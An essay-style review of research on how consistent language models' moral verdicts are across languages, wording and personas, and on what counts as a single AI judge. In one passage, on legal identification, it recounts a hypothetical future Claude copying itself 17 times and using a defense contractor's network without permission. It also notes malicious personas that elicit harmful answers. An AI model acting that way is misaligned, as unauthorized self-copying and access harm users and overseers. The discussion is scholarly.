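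The objection also assumes that the model has a judgment of its own behind the role, which Shanahan and colleagues deny.

Even if the model is only portraying a character, the person who receives the verdict may treat it as advice. Someone who asks a companion app whether it was wrong to stop speaking to a sister may act on the answer, and that affects the sister whether or not the model was playing a character. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, some users consider models' moral advice at least as trustworthy as advice from people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that models given a moral stance can change people's moral views.

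Some personas are meant to give advice. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares characters designed for moral assistance, including a Socratic questioner, a rational counselor and a model of virtue. It concludes that different characters suit different moral situations. If a developer chose characters on this basis, that choice would be part of deciding what advice the user gets, so it would make little sense to dismiss the resulting verdict as fiction.

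The objection still matters for deciding what a model's own moral view is, if it has one, but the reply is about whether a product gives consistent advice, which doesn't depend on whether the model is sincere. It matters more whether the user knows about the role. Someone who asks a chatbot to answer as Machiavelli can take that into account, but a person talking to a company's chatbot that plays a kindly grandmother may not know that the company wrote the character, or that the same model might have given a different verdict as a fitness coach.

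## Whether a model keeps a recognisable pattern of judgment across languages

A model may change some of its verdicts when the language of the question changes and still judge in a way that distinguishes it from other models. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) describes two extremes. A polyglot expresses the same values in every language. A multitude acts like several monolingual models, each with its own values, and the language of the question determines which one answers.

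Earlier evidence leaned toward consistency across languages. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested whether models answer translations of a question similarly, as a person fluent in several languages should. Using English, Chinese, German and Japanese, they found that large models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o were fairly consistent, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. However, GPT-4 had written and translated the questions.

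### Polyglot on some questions, multitude on others

Labat and colleagues wanted human translations, so they assembled 142 questions from the European Values Study in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They tested 24 that had five answer options, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They tried all 120 orders of the options, two kinds of label (letters and numbers) and three ways of ending the prompt, which made 720 versions of each question per language, or 5,760 across the eight languages. They took the label with the highest probability as the model's answer.

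The researchers first put ten of the questions to more than 30 open-weight models. Most changed their answers so much with the order and format that a test of language would have meant little. Only seven gave their most common answer in more than 40% of the versions, compared with 20% expected by chance, and went on to the full test. All seven are now old. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time, or 77% after the researchers merged the options into agree, neutral and disagree.

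To measure the influence of language, they calculated the entropy H(R) of each model's responses R. With three options, entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same response and 1.58 bits if it gives all three equally often. The mutual information is the amount by which the entropy falls once the question language L is known:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

For Llama 3.1 70B, the average entropy was 0.84 bits, and knowing the language reduced it by 0.19 bits. Across the seven models, language accounted for about a sixth to a third of the uncertainty.

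Labat and colleagues conclude that language was more informative than the order of the options. Their conclusion depends on adjusting for the fact that there are 120 possible orders and only eight languages. Without the adjustment, order was more informative for four of the seven models, so language mattered about as much as an arbitrary feature of the prompt.

The averages also conceal a sharp split between questions. The table shows in how many of the eight languages the most common answer was agree, neutral or disagree:

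| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Men have more right to scarce jobs than women | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as others | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Adult children have the main duty to care for ill parents | 8 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 7 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
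| Work should always come before spare time | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 5 |

All seven models rejected the statement about men's right to jobs in every language. Their answers were nearly as uniform on same-sex parents and on giving up income to prevent pollution. Answers varied most between languages on questions about work and family duties.

Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harm may have made their answers on discrimination and the environment steady. But a statement about giving citizens priority over immigrants for jobs also involves discrimination, and the answers to it were much less steady. That statement is a poor test of the effect of language alone, because the English version names British people and the versions in other languages presumably name their own country's citizens.

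Neither hypothesis fits these results. The same model can behave like a polyglot on women's employment and like a multitude on work and leisure.

### Building a judgment profile

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) looked for a recognisable pattern of judgment in eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Mistral Medium 3.5. Readers can similarly recognise a film critic by the films she likes more than other critics do, even if her ratings have changed over the years. The study collected 1.1 million replies in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Korean to questions about up to 105 short cases (45 in French and Korean). The cases ranged from acceptable acts to contested ones and clear violations.

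The researchers asked about each case with opposite terms, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" Let q_w be the share of clear replies that judge the act wrong when the question names "wrong", and q_r the share that judge it wrong when the question names "right". Then:

judgment: s = (q_w + q_r) / 2

answering habit: b = (q_w − q_r) / 2

Suppose a model calls Finn's act wrong in 80% of its replies to the first question and 100% of its replies to the second. Its judgment score is 0.9 and its habit score is −0.1, so it has a slight bias toward answering "no", whichever term the question names. The researchers repeated this with other pairs of terms, such as "oppose" and "support", and averaged the results. A judgment profile is the list of one model's scores for all the cases in one language, so eight models and six languages give 48 profiles.

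Asking both ways is important because a habit of answering toward one end of a scale can look like a character. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that includes opposites such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but models tended to answer toward the same end of the scale on both. This tendency accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

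Two profiles can also look alike because nearly every judge agrees about the easy cases. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' value scores in English and Chinese and found that each model's scores correlated closely across the two languages, with coefficients from 0.954 to 0.991. Two different models' scores could correlate almost as closely if both models ranked kindness far above power.

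Huang and colleagues therefore removed the consensus. For each case i in a given language, they subtracted the average score of all the models, s̄ᵢ, from the model's own score, sᵢ. They then subtracted the model's average difference across the cases, which removes its overall severity:

dᵢ = sᵢ − s̄ᵢ

residualᵢ = dᵢ − d̄

Here is an invented example with three cases:

| | English: all models | English: this model | Chinese: all models | Chinese: this model |
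|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Case B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Case C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In both English and Chinese, the model differs from the average by 0, +0.20 and −0.05. Subtracting its average difference of +0.05 leaves residuals of −0.05, +0.15 and −0.10, so the model stands out in both languages for its severity on case B. Yet it usually condemns the act in case B when asked in English and usually doesn't when asked in Chinese.

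### How recognizable the models are

Huang and colleagues matched each of the 48 profiles to the most similar of the other 47. Five of those 47 come from the same model as the profile being matched, so random matching would pair about 5 of the 48 profiles with another from the same model. In one version of the test, the model chose between two written-out propositions, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". In another, it answered freely in a sentence, and Claude Sonnet 5 classified the verdict.

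| | Written-out propositions | Free sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest profile is the same model, consensus removed | 39 of 48 | 15 of 48 |
| Nearest profile is the same model, original scores | 25 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Correlation: same model, different languages | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correlation: same language, different models | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Average difference per case: same model, different languages | 0.10 | 0.07 |
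| Average difference per case: same language, different models | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The correlations in the table use the original scores. With written-out propositions, a model's scores correlated more strongly with its own scores in another language (0.88) than with other models' scores in the same language (0.81). This is evidence against the pure form of the multitude, in which language would matter more than the model. The gap is modest because all the models condemn the violations and excuse most of the acceptable acts. Among the violations alone, the correlation was no higher for the same model (0.43) than for the same language (0.46). Among the acceptable cases, where the models disagreed more, it was 0.79 for the same model and 0.69 for the same language.

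Some models were much easier to recognize than others. With the consensus removed, GPT-6.1 sol's profiles in different languages correlated at 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the pair of languages. The range was 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen3.8 27B and about 0 to 0.54 for GPT-6 luna. Luna and sol are both OpenAI models, so having the same developer doesn't guarantee similar consistency. The test allowed sol a little reasoning before it answered and luna none, which may explain some of the difference.

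Free sentences made the models much harder to identify, although their scores changed less from one language to another. Huang and colleagues suggest, but haven't established, that the models were harder to identify because free sentences leave less detail to work with. In that format, 81% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49% for written-out propositions. If most models call an act wrong every time, their scores don't show which of them came closest to excusing it. Free sentences are also closer to what users receive, and in that format the best match for most profiles came from a different model.

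The most recognisable model, sol, had almost no preference for the term in the question or for the option listed second, so these answering habits can't explain its profile. Such habits might still help to identify a model, even in scores that balance opposite wordings. A model that always chose the proposition containing the term in the question would score exactly 0.5 on every case. A weaker habit would do this only on cases where the model had no firm view, giving it middling scores where other models leaned one way. If the model had the same habit in every language, those middling scores could make it recognisable.

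### When "yes" does not affirm the question

In a further test, Huang and colleagues told the models to begin their sentence with "yes" or "no". They scored each reply twice, once from the opening word by a fixed rule and once from the whole sentence. The two scores conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

Three other judging setups, all using more reasoning, checked a sample of the conflicts. They supported the reading of the whole sentence in 93% to 96% of the conflicts that followed negative questions, but in only about half of those that followed plain questions. The true rate of conflict after plain questions is therefore probably lower than 3.3%.

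Negative questions confuse people too. Someone who answers "yes" to "Do you not agree?" may mean "I do agree" or "that's right, I don't". Japanese speakers typically use *hai* ("yes") to confirm the negative, while German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for rejecting it.

How the models used "yes" and "no" varied with both the language and the construction of the question. After English questions like the one about Finn, 97% of replies used "yes" to mean that the act was wrong and "no" to mean that it wasn't. For the corresponding Chinese construction, the figure was 21%. Suppose these percentages applied to a model that judged an act wrong every time in both languages. If "yes" were counted as "wrong", the model would appear to condemn the act 97% of the time in English and 21% in Chinese, a 76-point difference due entirely to the scoring.

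Human ratings, collected in English for some of the cases, provide another check. When Huang and colleagues scored the opening word, the average correlation with these ratings was 0.60 after plain questions but 0.25 after negative ones. With free sentences, it was 0.63 after both kinds of question.

A test that uses plain questions, as Li and colleagues' does, avoids this error but may have a smaller one. After plain questions, the opening word leaned toward "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, with an average habit score of −0.11. A test that only asked "Was this wrong?" would therefore understate how often the models condemn an act by about 11 percentage points on average. The size of the lean varied across the combinations, so it could be mistaken for a difference in moral severity between languages.

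Li and colleagues found that models' verdicts shifted about 7 points toward leniency when they reasoned in Chinese. A stronger tendency to answer "no" in Chinese could produce a shift that small, and their study can't rule this out because it asked only whether the author had acted wrongly. However, its models reasoned at length before answering, unlike most of the models in the newer study.

Reasoning can considerably weaken a model's tendency to answer "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models in English whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning and about −0.2 with it. When models stated a decision in their own words instead of answering yes or no, their decisions correlated strongly with their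 numerical ratings of the same actions (median correlation 0.87).

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five older models leaned toward answering "no" in English but showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. The questions concerned legal texts, not moral cases. Still, the result is another reason to ask each question both ways in every language, since a bias measured in English may not appear in others.

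### How far wording can move a verdict in English

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gives an idea of how much a change of wording can do without a change of language. The study put trolley dilemmas to four OpenAI models, all now old, and asked for a yes or no. These are the percentages of "yes" answers from the two models that don't reason before answering:

| | GPT-4o: pull the lever | GPT-4o mini: push the man |
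|---|---|---|
| Names the dilemma and asks "Should I…?" | 14 | 7 |
| Describes the dilemma and asks "Should I…?" | 100 | 0 |
| Names the dilemma and asks "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99 | 92 |

With the original wording, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. In the other 69% of replies, it refused or gave no clear answer. Its jump to 99% or 100% "yes" is therefore not a reversal of its moral view. A study that counted everything except "yes" as opposition would mistake refusals and unclear answers for a moral principle. Differences between languages in how often a model refuses could cause the same mistake.

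GPT-4o mini's change on the footbridge dilemma looks more like a real reversal, since the model went from almost always answering "no" to almost always answering "yes". But the two questions aren't equivalent, because someone can consistently think an act is permissible and still advise against it. Himmelreich also doubts that the model's answers mean much, because on the lever dilemma it said "yes" even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

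GPT-4o's answers also varied by date. It answered "yes" to the original lever question 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% on March 14, with the same prompt and model version. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. If researchers had tested English on the first date and Chinese on the second, they could have found a 16-point difference that had nothing to do with language.

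Results from two famous dilemmas and a few old models from one company show how large the effect of wording can be, but they don't establish its usual size. The newer models in Huang and colleagues' study were steadier. Changing the form of the question, for example by asking "wrong or right?" instead of "wrong?", typically moved the free-sentence scores by 0.04 or 0.05 per case, while changing the language moved them by 0.07. With written-out propositions, the figures were 0.06 to 0.07 for the form of the question and 0.10 for the language. Changing the language had the larger effect, but rewording the question had more than half as much effect.

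### Changed verdicts behind a recognizable profile

An average change of 0.10 per case would mean 10 reversed verdicts in every 100 if every score were 0 or 1. If every score instead moved by exactly 0.10, only verdicts near the midpoint would change. About half the scores for written-out propositions were 0 or 1, so the true effect is probably a mixture of the two. The change averaged 0.05 on violations, 0.09 on contested cases and 0.14 on acceptable ones, so users asking about harmless behavior may see more variation than those asking about something plainly wrong.

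Some of that variation is related to the answer format. Within a single language, switching from free sentences to written-out propositions typically changed a model's scores by 0.10 per case, as much as changing the language did. A profile therefore depends on the answer format as well as the model.

The method for finding what is peculiar to a model also hides any change that the models share. If all eight became more lenient about the same cases in Korean, the consensus would move with them and their residuals would stay the same. A translation error that affected every model equally would also drop out, which is an advantage, but users would still get different verdicts in Korean. Subtracting each model's average likewise removes any change in its overall severity, the kind of change that left Li and colleagues' ranking of moral concerns largely intact.

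Such shared shifts do occur, at least in political writing. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the language moved the neutral point more than the choice of model did. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so correcting for each language's general lean wouldn't remove the differences. Moral verdicts seem to depend more on the model. In Huang and colleagues' data for English, Chinese, German and Japanese, differences between models accounted for 84% of the variation in average severity, and language by itself had little effect.

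Differences in the measures may partly explain the contrast. A bias that affects all of a model's passages equally doesn't move the neutral point, but it would still show up on the common scale that Huang and colleagues used for verdicts.

A recognizable profile is good evidence that something about how a model judges carries over between languages. It could come from values the model applies in every language, or from separate habits for each language that the same training made similar. Huang and colleagues caution that the profile is not evidence of a "language-free internal state". It also doesn't settle whether the model is one judge, which depends on what makes two verdicts the work of the same judge. A model can remain recognizable by its differences from other models even when its verdict on a particular case changes.

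## What counts as the judge: the model, the conversation or the persona

Suppose a model condemns a lie when asked in English and excuses the same lie when asked in Arabic. Whether one judge has contradicted itself or two judges have disagreed depends on which of the model's answers belong to the same mind, or to the same thing that people treat as having one. Philosophers call this the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that it arises even for someone who thinks a model's beliefs are only a useful fiction.

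### The weights or the conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) tries to identify what answers a chatbot's user, without assuming that it has real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a "quasi-belief", which a system has if we can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map qualifies, in Chalmers's own example, because it quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout. A chatbot that calls a lie wrong easily meets this standard, so we can ask what holds that quasi-opinion without first deciding whether machines think.

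According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers sets five conditions for a candidate. It must actually process the user's messages and produce the replies. It must also last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, hold the beliefs it appears to hold, and be a single unified system.

Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the model itself, meaning the network's weights and design. A model is an abstract object that could exist without ever running, as a symphony could exist without being performed. It also stays the same throughout a conversation, while whatever is answering the user seems to learn. Finally, a model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits all its behavior.

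This last reason is weaker for moral verdicts than for behavior in general. Models keep many of their verdicts across languages, especially on clear violations, and Huang and colleagues could often recognize a model by its judgments in another language. A model that gives the same answer about 80% of the time is still fairly coherent.

The computer running the model is a worse candidate. Successive messages in one conversation may go to machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles many other conversations at once. Chalmers therefore turns to "virtual" entities, which depend on hardware but not on any particular piece of it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart even though computers around the world maintain it.

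One such entity is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Chalmers prefers the thread, because a chat service may change models partway through a conversation. On his account, an instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history, and a thread is a chain of successors. If a service answers a quick question with a fast model and sends the difficult follow-up to a reasoning model, the user has talked to two virtual instances but only one thread.

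Beckmann and Butlin think that the change of model brings in a new mind. When a model processes a token, it stores numerical records that it uses to process later tokens. These records can include plans. In one experiment, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it ended its own line with "rabbit". Researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" before Claude had written the first word of that line. A second model taking over after two words would receive the words but not the plan. It would have to reread the text and form its own plan, and might end the line with "habit". Similarly, a model that takes over a half-finished moral argument may plan a different conclusion from the first model's.

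Beckmann and Butlin also use these stored records to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the weights last through a conversation and concludes that the persisting conversation partner is an illusion. They reply that the connections between tokens are much richer than a transcript. In Llama 3 70B, processing the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens. The rhyming example shows that some of these links carry something like an intention, though their number alone doesn't prove that they make up a mind.

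### A persona within one conversation or across many

A chatbot's character can change within a conversation. Congdon objects that one instruction to play a villain can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, so these quasi-beliefs may be predictions about what suits the context rather than a stable psychology. Beckmann and Butlin conclude instead from such changes that the mind may be the persona, meaning a stable profile of values and traits that a model can return to. They propose two ways of counting.

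On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. The main example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the kind of conscious being that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. If a long conversation moves the model from its default assistant to Aura, one mind has replaced another. The view's advantage is that each mind is coherent, because a single set of values can explain what it does.

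One objection to the instance-persona view, on which a new persona is a new mind, comes from the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we don't usually think that a second person had taken over his body. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the body matters for people in a way that hardware doesn't for a language model. They find it harder to account for the fact that Gage kept his memories. The persona Aura also has access to everything the model stored while it was still the default assistant, so on the instance-persona view a new mind starts with another mind's memories.

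The model-persona view goes further and counts the same persona in different conversations as one mind. On this view, the mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce behavior whenever the persona is active. Suppose a user loses their account, starts again with the same model and gets it to act as Aura again. It's natural to say that the user has recovered Aura to some extent. Similarly, the default assistant advising a user in Cairo would be the same judge as the one advising a user in Chicago.

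Treating these conversations as one mind is difficult because they share no memories. If two users tell Aura conflicting things about a recent event, that mind will believe both. Beckmann and Butlin accept this and compare the mind to something with many branches. They find it no stranger for branches to disagree because of different experiences than for a person to believe different things at different times.

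### Measuring the distance from the default assistant

The persona views need evidence that something inside the model corresponds to a persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer and ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers per role.

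While a model writes, its internal state at each token is a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the answers in which a model fully played a role, which gave a typical state hᵢ for each of N roles. They did the same for the default assistant to get h_A. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's state and the average role's:

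v = h_A − (1 / N) Σᵢ hᵢ

For any new answer with average activations h, the position on the axis is:

position = (h · v) / |v|

A higher value on the axis means that the model is closer to its default assistant. When the researchers analyzed the roles without singling out the assistant, the largest difference among the roles lay in nearly the same direction, so the axis reflects more than the researchers' own categories. A model's position on the axis also affects its behavior. Some prompts get harmful answers by assigning the model a malicious persona. Preventing the activations in Qwen and Llama from falling below a typical assistant value cut such answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on tests of ability.

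The researchers also followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the default assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional distress were among those that caused drift. A person describing a painful family quarrel may therefore get a verdict from a model that has drifted further from the default assistant than the one answering a researcher's trolley problem, even though neither user assigned a persona.

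However, a position on the axis can't identify the judge. Suppose two numbers describe a model's state, and the first is its position on the axis. The assistant might be at (10, 0), an angel at (2, 5) and a demon at (2, −5). The angel and the demon have the same position on the axis but very different moral values. Lu and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with the demon giving more harmful answers than an angel about equally far from the assistant. Even if two conversations matched on every number, they would be in the same state but still be separate conversations.

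The model-persona view also requires a fact about when one persona ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model tends to settle into certain regions of its internal space and resists leaving them. They cite the assistant as the best example, along with the malicious persona that appears after training on insecure code. But Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position in that space. They conclude that the position depends more on that message than on where the model was before. If so, a model may leave these regions fairly easily. The evidence is not decisive, because messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other and the analysis did not include the model's previous position as a competing predictor.

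A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a persona lasts partly because the model draws on stored records of its own earlier replies. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted the persona Aura and edited those records, moving them toward the assistant persona without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original records and a language model all ten times with the edited ones. This supports treating a persona as connected within one conversation, but a new conversation has no such records to draw on.

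### The author and the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who has learned to write many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the default assistant. On this account, the judge would be the assistant rather than the network that generates it, because it makes sense to attribute beliefs and values to the assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, even if it makes little sense to attribute them to the network.

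Chalmers rejects the comparison with acting. According to *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he wrote that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Lindsey replied that a model can also write John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, and it would be odd to say the model realizes Kennedy. If the two cases work the same way, the default assistant is no more the real judge than any other character. Developers have trained the assistant far more thoroughly, but that may be a difference of degree.

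Some evidence suggests that the assistant's values also affect what the model writes outside the assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which Claude prefers, and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model usually favored neither result strongly across 50 versions of the test.

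The assistant's preferences affected the text even though the assistant wasn't speaking. One explanation is that the network itself has acquired those preferences, which would strengthen the case for counting the model as the judge. Another is that the assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter.

They also describe a case in which an outside observer can't count the characters. In it, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The user would read the same denial either way. Similarly, a model that is stricter in English than in Arabic could be playing one assistant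 whose standard changes with the language, or two assistants with different fixed standards.

### One judge or two

The table applies the four candidates to pairs of answers with opposite verdicts. It assumes that the default assistant answers in both English and Arabic.

| | The model | The conversation | Persona within a conversation | Persona across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, separate conversations | One | Two | Two | One |
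| English and Arabic, same conversation | One | One | One | One |
| Conservative and progressive personas, separate conversations | One | Two | Two | One or two |
| Conservative and progressive personas, same conversation | One | One | One or two | One or two |
| Two samples of one prompt | One | Two | Two | One |

The uncertain entries depend on how much a political persona changes the model internally. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from mere roles, which the default assistant can play while remaining the default assistant. They cite a study in which models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin gave convincing answers, but their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. If the prompt "You are a conservative person" produces only a role, the same judge is playing both the conservative and the progressive. If it changes what the model internally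 represents as right and wrong, there are two judges under the persona views.

Other studies they cite make the second possibility hard to dismiss. One found an internal direction that tracks a model's preference for a task. Activation along it was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email when the model was the default assistant, but high for the phishing email when it took on a malicious persona. Researchers could test political personas similarly by finding a direction that tracks moral disapproval and checking whether activation along it changes with the persona or only the final answer does.

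Two samples of one prompt are the hardest case for the conversation view. If a user regenerates a reply halfway through a conversation, the conversation splits into two branches with an equal claim to be the original. Counting the branches as two judges also seems excessive when they differ only by a random draw. On this view, a model that condemns a lie in seven samples out of ten would be seven strict judges and three lenient ones, although it is more natural to say that the model has no settled opinion.

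The conversation view also changes what a flip rate means. Li and colleagues, for example, compared answers to separate requests. If each request creates a new judge, their flip rates measure how often judges produced by the same weights disagree, not how often one judge contradicts itself. The figures are just as useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model, since the user can't choose which judge will answer.

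### Counting judges for a purpose

How we should count AIs may depend on why we are counting them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as a legal problem. In its opening story, a future version of Claude makes 17 copies of itself to improve a user's internet connection. The copies work with AI systems from other companies, and the user's home ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. We must know which AI to hold legally responsible, because penalizing a different one won't deter it.

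Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. If a company's chatbot plays a kindly grandmother and gives harmful moral advice, thin identification would lead to the company, however many minds the chatbot has. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, since only something with stable goals will respond to incentives.

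They doubt that such units already have clear boundaries, so they propose creating units that do. Each one, an "algorithmic corporation", would have a human owner, hold property and act through AIs that carry its digital certificate. Those AIs would have a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. Several AIs could then count as one unit even if they disagreed about a particular case, much as an appeals court issues one ruling even when its judges are divided. This works for liability, but a user still wouldn't know whose moral opinion they had received.

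A related approach counts agents by their beliefs as well as their goals. Beckmann and Butlin describe Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's view, on which something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough. The best way to divide up an AI is then the one that gives accurate predictions from simple, coherent sets of beliefs and desires, with no more divisions than necessary. Goldstein and Lederman choose the individual instance rather than the model.

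If their test were applied only to moral verdicts, however, it might yield fewer judges. Li and colleagues found that models were more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese but ranked moral concerns in much the same order. One set of priorities with an adjustment for leniency would be simpler than two unrelated sets and might predict the verdicts nearly as well. Two sets would do better if a model's priorities differed completely between languages.

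*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) discusses Claude's character without settling how many separate entities Claude is. People who use Claude a lot sometimes read an unfamiliar text and feel that it is typical of Claude. They are recognizing a character, and can do so without knowing which model, conversation or mind produced the text. Loi compares this to recognizing David Gilmour's style in a new guitar solo, even though the player may be someone imitating him.

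Character and individual are distinct, since a new conversation can have the familiar character without any connection to the old one, and a single conversation can continue after its character has changed. Loi doesn't claim to have shown that Claude has such a character. Showing this would require blind tests in which people recognized the character across unfamiliar tasks, with the brand name and favorite phrases removed.

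The judgment profiles in Huang and colleagues' study are a statistical counterpart to this kind of recognition. On Loi's account, those profiles could be sound and still not settle whether the English and Arabic answers come from one judge. Many users may care more about the judge's character than about whether it is the same judge. Someone who values how a chatbot weighs both sides of a quarrel loses something if an update changes that, whether or not the same individual survives.

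### From different verdicts to different judges

Differing verdicts do not by themselves show that there are two judges. The table would look the same if the verdicts agreed. The model view counts one judge however much the answers conflict, and the conversation view counts two even if the answers are identical. Disagreement is evidence of more than one judge only if coherence is part of what makes something a single judge, as it is on the persona views and according to Goldstein and Lederman.

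Contradictory verdicts are weak evidence that a model contains more than one judge, because people contradict themselves too. A father may sincerely call all lying wrong and that same evening lie to his children about the dog's death. He may believe two incompatible things, or his may be a case of what Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls "in-between" believing, where it is not quite right to say either that someone has a belief or that they lack it. A model that condemns a lie in half its samples fits this description at least as well as it fits that of two judges with firm opinions.

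Beckmann and Butlin's defense of a mind with conflicting branches relies on the branches having learned different things, which limits its use here. Two samples of one prompt have received the same information, so no difference in experience explains their disagreement. English and Arabic versions of a dilemma fall between these two cases, because a translation can suggest different background facts.

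The father counts as one person partly because the contradiction is *his* problem. If his daughter points it out, he can't dismiss the lie as somebody else's. He has to defend it, give up his principle or admit that he did wrong, and his decision may affect what he does next time. A comparable test for a model would be to show it both of its answers and check whether it acknowledges and resolves the conflict.

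Something like this happens by accident within single replies. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself and apologized. They suspect that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the assistant, one that says no to apparent trick questions and one that gets arithmetic right. The correction shows that a model can detect and repair a conflict unprompted. But arithmetic has an agreed answer, which makes the repair much easier than it would be for a moral verdict.

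An experiment would need to check that the model has a good reason for treating the answers as its own. Models tend to stay consistent with the words in their part of a conversation, even if someone else inserted them. Researchers could therefore show a model its real answers in some trials and another model's answers, labeled as its own, in others. If it defended or reconciled both in the same way, its acknowledgment would show only that it accepts the label.

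Researchers should also hold the discussion in both languages. Suppose a model is reliably strict in English and lenient in Arabic on 100 dilemmas, and is then shown both answers to each. If it settles on the strict verdict for the same 80 dilemmas in both languages, that suggests a single standard that it had applied unevenly. If it settles on the strict verdict for 80 dilemmas in English but only 20 in Arabic, the case for two standards is stronger. Two standards wouldn't have to mean two judges, but a disagreement that persists after the model has seen both answers is much more like one between two people.

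The test is more limited for a model than for the father. On the conversation view, a new conversation containing both answers is a third judge reviewing the opinions of two others. Its decision doesn't change the weights, so the next English speaker and the next Arabic speaker will probably get the same conflicting verdicts as before. A memory feature could carry the decision into one user's later conversations, but other users would not benefit unless the developer trained the model on it.

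## What the variation means for treating a model as an ideal observer

A person who receives a single verdict from a model has to decide how far to rely on it. Ideal observer theories offer a demanding standard, which is how a fully informed and impartial judge would react. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that such theories explain why people value advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent. A capable model can draw on a great deal of information and has no money or family at stake in a user's quarrel, so it may seem more knowledgeable and impartial than most people, but consistency is harder for it to achieve.

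### Firth's observer

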